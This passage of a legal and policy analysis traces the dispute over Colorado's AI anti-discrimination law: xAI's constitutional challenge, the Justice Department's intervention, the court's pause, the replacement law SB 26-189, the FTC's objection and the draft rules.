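President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, signed on 23 April 2025, directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and the attorney general to consider whether state laws imposing it were unconstitutional or preempted. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so workers kept their right to sue, but they lost much of the help they might have had from federal agencies. State enforcement therefore became more important to supporters of disparate-impact liability and a more obvious target for the administration.

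A second order, on 11 December 2025, dealt with state AI laws and singled out Colorado's. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, quote the order's accusation that the law would force AI models "to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws and told the Commerce Department to publish a list of onerous ones by 11 March 2026, which the department had not done by late April. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a federal proposal in July 2026 still named Colorado's law, even though it had been repealed.

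The charge of "false results" is right about only some systems. If the warehouse software accurately measures lifting strength, raising women's scores would make the scores less accurate, but an employer that proved business necessity would not have to raise them. If the software penalizes career breaks that are irrelevant to the work, removing the penalty makes the scores more accurate. Correcting the hospital software that Ball discussed likewise brought its scores closer to patients' real needs.

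### xAI's constitutional claims

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. The think tanks had argued that SB 24-205 was bad policy, but xAI argued that it was unconstitutional. A judge could accept everything Ball and Thierer wrote about compliance and still rule for Colorado, because whether a law is good policy is a matter for legislators. The state has filed no answer on the merits, and the best replies to xAI's arguments so far come from the statute, earlier court decisions and legal scholars.

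xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six counts, of which the first concerns free speech. xAI argued that choosing training data and tuning a model are expressive acts, and that avoiding discriminatory results would force it to change Grok's answers to suit Colorado's views on fairness. It added that users have a right to receive the unaltered answers. This is plausible when someone asks Grok about history or politics. It is weaker when an employer uses Grok to rank applicants, because laws against discrimination have always reached words that carry out a decision. The Supreme Court's own example, from 2006, is that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

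The duty of care also covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". xAI already prohibited consumers from using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about jobs, credit and housing, but it did not expressly prohibit business customers from doing so. It could have reduced its exposure by adding a similar clause for business customers, though it would have lost sales in markets it was trying to enter.

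In its second count, xAI attacked the disclosure duties as compelled speech. Courts apply a lenient test when a state requires factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial advertising. xAI argued that this test did not apply because experts disagree about what counts as algorithmic bias and how to measure it. It cited a 2025 decision of the same Colorado court, *NetChoice v. Weiser*, to argue that compelled statements about a product's risks face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The second count is probably a more serious threat to such laws than the first. But a court had already refused xAI's request to block California's law on training-data disclosure, and that case was on appeal in April, according to Cooper and colleagues.

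xAI also suggested that Colorado could simply test the models itself. The state could test Grok, but it could not easily test how a particular lender had set Grok up, or what had happened to that lender's applicants.

The third and fourth counts concerned trade between states. SB 24-205 protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so xAI imagined a resident receiving treatment at an out-of-state clinic that used Grok. It argued that Colorado had no power over such a transaction, and that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits. But the Supreme Court held in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) that a state law is not automatically invalid because it has effects outside the state. The passage xAI relied on concerns companies with "no connection to the State", whereas the Colorado law applied to developers doing business there, and xAI acknowledged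 having Colorado customers. To show the burden on commerce, xAI argued that it would have to alter its products nationwide to satisfy one state, that retraining Grok would require "significant economic and engineering investment", and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American AI. It did not estimate the size of any of these burdens in its argument on this count.

xAI's account of the benefits is hard to reconcile with its first count. In the free-speech argument, it described existing state and federal laws as prohibitions on intentional discrimination and accused SB 24-205 of targeting "raw statistical imbalances". In the commerce argument, it said that federal statutes and their Colorado equivalents "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. If the second statement is correct, xAI's customers had to avoid those outcomes anyway, and the Colorado law changed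 less than the company feared.

In its fifth count, on vagueness, xAI turned Thierer's objection into a constitutional claim. It asked how much care was "reasonable" and whether one consumer's complaint would be a "credible report" that obliged it to notify the attorney general, who would both write the rules and enforce them. The second question is a good one, but a law does not violate due process merely because some cases under it will be difficult. Colorado had also not yet written the rules, which could have answered many of xAI's questions.

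The last count argued that the exemption for systems used solely to widen an applicant pool for diversity violated equal protection. xAI said it gave a safe harbour to developers who built racial preferences into their models and punished those who refused. That overstates the exemption, which would have let an employer advertise engineering jobs to more women but not raise their scores once they had applied. A general-purpose model like Grok could also hardly have had outreach as its sole purpose. xAI's argument is stronger for outreach aimed at people of a particular race, which is itself legally contested. A court that agreed might have struck down only the exemption.

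### The Justice Department joins

The federal government intervened on 24 April, relying only on equal protection. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state AI regulation. The Justice Department's press release (2026) accused Colorado of requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

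The department's legal argument, which the law firm Proskauer (2026) quotes, was more careful and made two claims. The first was that the law "compels AI developers and deployers to discriminate", because they could prevent the risk of unequal outcomes only by taking race and sex into account when they built and used their systems. The second, which was close to xAI's own objection, was that the diversity exemption authorized intentional discrimination.

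The word "unlawful" is only a partial answer to the first claim, because companies had to act on foreseeable risks before any court had decided whether a disparity was justified. A nervous company might adjust its software until its results matched across demographic groups. The department predicted this in a passage that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces: "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". But Title VII creates the same pressure, so the argument, if it succeeded, would threaten a federal statute that has prohibited unjustified disparate impact since 1991. Thierer's preference for existing law does not require challenging that statute.

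The Supreme Court has left this question open. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled that the city of New Haven had intentionally discriminated against firefighters who did well on a promotion exam when it discarded the results because they showed large racial disparities. The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. The Harvard chapter relies on that passage to defend testing a system for bias before use and making later changes that affect only future applicants. On this reading, the warehouse employer could drop the penalty for career breaks before its next round of hiring but should not rescore applicants it has already screened. The chapter acknowledges that the Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions strengthened doubts about the whole doctrine.

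### A pause without a ruling

Weiser had called the law "really problematic" in August 2025, and he joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case while legislators considered a replacement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) prohibits the attorney general from starting an investigation or other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and its wording does not limit the protection to xAI. Chung cited convenience and cost, and did not consider whether the constitutional claims were correct.

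xAI must make its request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules under the law or its replacement. Those rules were still an interim draft on 26 October 2026, according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. When the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse updated its docket on 16 November, xAI had not filed the request, the pause remained in force, and the latest entries concerned a lawyer's withdrawal in October. SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes. If xAI continues, it will have to rewrite much of its complaint, and unless the court changes the order, the attorney general will be unable to enforce the new law when it begins.

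## From repeal attempts to replacement: what critics wanted and what Colorado enacted

Colorado officials wanted to rewrite SB 24-205 long before xAI sued. The free-market critics wanted the law gone but differed on what should replace it. Ball and R Street preferred to rely on existing civil rights and consumer laws, and R Street also wanted Congress to set a single national policy that would override most state rules. The Reason Foundation proposed public research and free testing tools.

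### Enforcing the laws that already existed

The R Street Institute's *Colorado's AI law sparks regret*, which appeared shortly before a special legislative session in August 2025, recommended a "try-first" approach. Companies would release their products, officials would study any resulting harm, and legislators would act only if existing law proved inadequate. It argued that checking algorithms for discrimination in advance treated companies as guilty until proven innocent. Ball had likewise objected to "preemptive" duties. In the Cato Institute commentary *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2026) wrote that Colorado could enforce existing laws against people who used AI illegally.

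*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows how far those laws can reach. Derek Mobley says he applied for 80 to 100 jobs from 2018 onwards, and he alleges that Workday's screening software disproportionately rejects applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday only sells the software, and its customers do the hiring. The court still found it plausible that the software takes part in hiring decisions, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

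In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday objected that its software might affect applicants differently from one employer to the next, but the judge thought it enough that all the applicants claimed to have lost the chance to compete on equal terms (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday's filings put the number of rejected applications in the period at about 1.1 billion, a scale that a state regulator investigating one employer at a time could hardly match.

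The case has also been slow. Mobley complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, in June 2021. The agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022 and he sued three months later, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). By June 2026, no court had decided whether the software discriminates. That month's ruling was still on a motion to dismiss, and Duane Morris, a law firm, notes that it was not a final ruling on the merits.

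Existing law is itself unsettled. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have read the statute that way, while the California district court rejected that reading in 2017. An older applicant may therefore have such a claim in San Francisco but not in Chicago, even if the same software rejected the applicant in both places.

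The approach also depends on someone being willing to sue. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) records that the agency had brought no case of its own over an employer's use of AI, even before President Trump told agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. EFF wanted individuals to have the right to sue under the Colorado Act, because no agency would ever have the resources to pursue every violation.

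Supporters of the Act replied that existing rights do little for people who do not know that software judged them. Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado's AI law* makes this argument jointly with the Center for Democracy and Technology, ACLU Colorado and two other groups. It cites a 2024 survey in which overwhelming majorities of Americans wanted explanations of AI-driven hiring decisions and a right to correct their data. The survey is good evidence of support for notice and correction, but much weaker evidence of support for impact assessments.

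In August 2025 Colorado legislators considered HB 25B-1008, which largely followed the existing-law approach. It would have repealed the Act and confirmed that discrimination laws apply to businesses using AI. EPIC (2025) objected that the bill offered no real protection because it "merely reiterates existing law". EPIC was right that such a bill would not help anyone discover discrimination. But restating the law can be useful where the law is in doubt. For example, a sentence making software vendors liable under state discrimination law could spare a plaintiff like Mobley a long argument over whether they are.

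### Public research and testing tools

The Reason Foundation doubted that Colorado needed more anti-discrimination law but offered an alternative for legislators who insisted on acting. Its *Colorado can lead on AI fairness without a regulatory straitjacket* proposed that the state first convene companies, universities and non-profits to find out where AI discrimination was happening. The group would then test ways to reduce it and publish the results, along with open-source tools and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). One example is the Bias Benchmark for QA, which can show whether a model assumes that a chief executive is male.

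This would help small companies that cannot afford a research team. It would also address both sides' complaint that nobody knew how common the problem was in Colorado. The plan's weakness is that participation would be voluntary. And like the state testing that xAI suggested, a benchmark cannot show what happened to a particular employer's applicants. That takes the employer's own records, which employers have less reason to share if they have something to hide.

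### Congress or the states?

R Street preferred a "light-touch" federal law that would define limited roles for the states and protect interstate AI commerce from them. In its August 2025 commentary, it accused legislators of using congressional inaction as an excuse to meddle in national issues, and said that the Constitution has no such exception. But states do not need one, because they can generally regulate business within their borders until Congress displaces their laws, subject to constitutional limits such as those xAI invoked.

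Writers published by Cato have disagreed about the value of state experiments. An article in its magazine *Regulation* (Cato Institute, 2024) described the Colorado law without condemning it and suggested that a working group of state legislators draft model legislation. It ended with the hope that "the laboratories of the states" would separate good policy from costly or unnecessary intervention. A year later, in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, Huddleston (2025) was much more skeptical. She thought that if AI needed regulation, Congress should provide it, and that federal law should set a ceiling on state requirements, though states could still control their own governments' use of AI. Her evidence on cost came mostly from state privacy laws, which are a reasonable comparison for the burden of complying with several states' rules at once but do not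 show what bias testing would cost.

Colorado's experience gives some support to both. The state found problems in its law and changed it, as one would hope from a laboratory. But because SB 24-205 did not take effect, nobody learned what an impact assessment would cost or how much discrimination it would uncover.

Inserra took up xAI's free-speech claim and compared an AI developer's choices to those of a newspaper's editors. He saw the diversity exemption as a sign that Colorado was favouring one viewpoint. He preferred the Texas law's requirement of intent but criticised that law too, and warned that conservative states could impose their own views on AI models in the same way. His argument, like xAI's, is weaker for software that scores applicants.

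Some Colorado officials also accepted the idea of federal preemption. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, Weiser wrote that a robust federal law could appropriately displace state rules if state attorneys general could enforce it. He opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Republicans in Congress proposed in 2025, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal standard. Polis supported the moratorium.

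### The failed amendments

Rodriguez, the main sponsor of the 2024 law, tried to amend it in spring 2025 with SB 25-318. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, called the draft inadequate and recommended delaying the law by a year. He thought companies that merely used AI should have to disclose it but not write costly impact assessments, and that any assessments should come from developers, with an exemption for startups. He said policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. Weiser shared the critics' worries about cost and small companies, but he still wanted developers to test their products in advance. The bill failed, and Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original law, blocked a last-minute delay with a filibuster.

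Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that began on 21 August 2025. Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, counts four competing bills and cites an Axios analysis that found about 150 lobbyists working on Rodriguez's bill alone. That bill, the AI Sunshine Act, would have kept the 2024 law's rights to notice, explanation and correction and dropped most of its other provisions. EPIC testified for it, so even some of the 2024 law's defenders were prepared to give up its impact assessments to save the individual rights.

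The deal collapsed over liability. Rodriguez's bill made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so either could have to pay in full for a violation to which both had contributed. When he removed some of the provision's protections for companies, the technology industry objected strongly. He then withdrew the provision, but too late to save the deal, and the legislature settled for moving the start date to 30 June 2026. Simon saw the delay as proof of the law's resilience, but Colorado replaced the law about nine months later.

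Polis then convened a working group of technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts. The group published a proposed bill on 17 March 2026, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34-1 and the House 57-6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

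### What SB 26-189 changed

The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) and never uses the phrase "algorithmic discrimination". The table compares the signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), with the 2024 law.

| Provision | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 | Did the critics get what they wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None | Yes |
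| Assessments | Risk programme, impact assessments and annual reviews for most deployers | None, but companies must keep compliance records for three years | Mostly |
| Scope test | AI output assists the decision and could alter it | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Partly |
| Notice | AI's role and purpose before a decision; main reasons after a refusal | Use of ADMT before a decision; its role within 30 days of a refusal | Partly |
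| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | On request after an adverse outcome, where "commercially reasonable" | Partly |
| Liability | The Act's own duty of care, alongside existing discrimination law | Existing discrimination law, with fault divided between developer and deployer | Partly |
| Cure period | None, but a defence for companies that found and fixed a violation | 60 days where a cure is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated; ends in 2030 | Mostly |

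Much would stay the same for the woman refused a loan in the earlier example. The lender would post a notice that it uses ADMT. After refusing her, it would explain what part the score played in the decision and how to correct her data and ask for a human review. She could correct a wrong income figure, but not the score itself. The lender would no longer have to check whether using the score led it to reject Black applicants without good reason.

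The law also requires less explanation. The Colorado Senate Democrats' press release *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) quotes the argument that people "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The statute lets an applicant ask for the types and sources of data behind an output, but it guarantees access to the "principal factors" only to the employee who conducts the human review.

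The reviewer must be trained and have the power to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not default to the software's output. But "commercially reasonable" is a looser condition than "technically feasible". A lender that refuses 10,000 people a month could review every case if it hired enough staff, but it may now argue that this would cost too much.

The new law's scope answers much of Ball's complaint about trivial uses. Of the seven uses of AI in hiring that he lists, it explicitly excludes advertising and routine scheduling. It probably also excludes bot filters, software that writes job descriptions, and tools that only extract facts from CVs for a person to read. It still covers filtering applicants and setting salaries, the two uses most likely to do serious harm, so the new list is a clear improvement on the old definition.

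The scope is wider in other respects. The 2024 law applied to AI, whereas ADMT can be any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to help make a decision about someone. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) warns that this definition could cover conventional scoring tools and rules-based systems. It is also unclear which employment decisions are covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* (2026) reads them as limited to hiring, but the statute lists existing employees among the people it protects, so a court might also apply it to promotions or dismissals.

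Small companies lost their exemption, but this matters little in practice because the law no longer requires anyone to carry out the risk programmes, assessments and reviews that the exemption covered. The main new burden on a small deployer is the three-year record-keeping rule. The industry also failed to remove the right to challenge any adverse decision, which the Colorado Technology Association had complained about in 2024.

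The liability section follows the critics' advice to rely on existing law, but it does not resolve the dispute over intent. Unlike Texas, Colorado did not require intent, so a company can still be liable for unintentional discrimination to whatever extent the state's older laws allow. A developer is liable only if the customer used its product as intended or advertised, and neither party can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. Complying with the new law is no defence to a discrimination claim and does not create the presumption of reasonable care that companies had under the old one. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that startups may prefer this uncertainty to paying for compliance in advance, while large, cautious companies may not.

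In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC regretted the loss of "important safety and testing requirements" and complained that many industries were exempt. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms count as complying with the law in their insurance business, and its main duties do not cover most health care decisions. Enforcement may also be weak, because the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

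### The FTC's objection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objected to the rewritten law in a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI, released on 1 July 2026 after commissioners approved it 2-0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. The commission argued that a company may deceive its customers if it secretly steers a model's answers towards an ideological goal, and that Colorado's law pushes companies to do this. It said such a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

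The FTC acknowledged that Colorado had changed its law but wrote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". According to Spencer Fane, it objected in particular to the liability section, which in its view exposes AI companies to claims over discriminatory results caused by their customers. That objection is surprising because the section applies state discrimination laws that already existed. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* makes a similar point about using civil rights law as the standard. If the FTC is right, the approach that R Street and Inserra recommended would face much the same objection. The deception theory also depends on secrecy, and a developer that told its customers it had removed a penalty for career breaks would not be deceiving them.

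EFF (2026) and its allies asked the FTC to withdraw its policy statement. They argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of which AI outputs are accurate, and that Section 5 cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has not preempted. The second argument is strong against a policy statement, which explains how an agency reads a statute but does not have the force of law.

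Some free-market critics also had reason to be uneasy, because the FTC was claiming the power to override a state law without a new act of Congress. That was far from the framework described in either of two Cato Institute texts. One, a blog post, supported preemption but warned against versions that would give federal agencies "greater unchecked authority" over AI. In the other, Huddleston had asked for clear direction from Congress before any agency acted broadly.

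### The draft rules

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules on refusal notices, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. Rules on what it means to "materially influence" a decision are optional. Weiser's office filed a draft covering both the required and optional rules on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October, the last day for comments. According to Byte Back (2026), the draft would also extend duties to "midstream" developers, the companies between the original developer and the final user.

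When the office published the draft, it was still asking basic questions, including how to define material influence and how to divide responsibility when an employer relies on a vendor's tool (Ogletree, 2026). Thierer had correctly predicted that entrepreneurs would have to wait for officials to interpret vague terms. The answers matter most in borderline cases, such as a tool that extracts facts from CVs and also highlights the "most relevant" ones. If highlighting counts as a recommendation, the employer owes every rejected applicant a notice and, where commercially reasonable, a human review, but it owes them nothing under the new law if highlighting only organises information.
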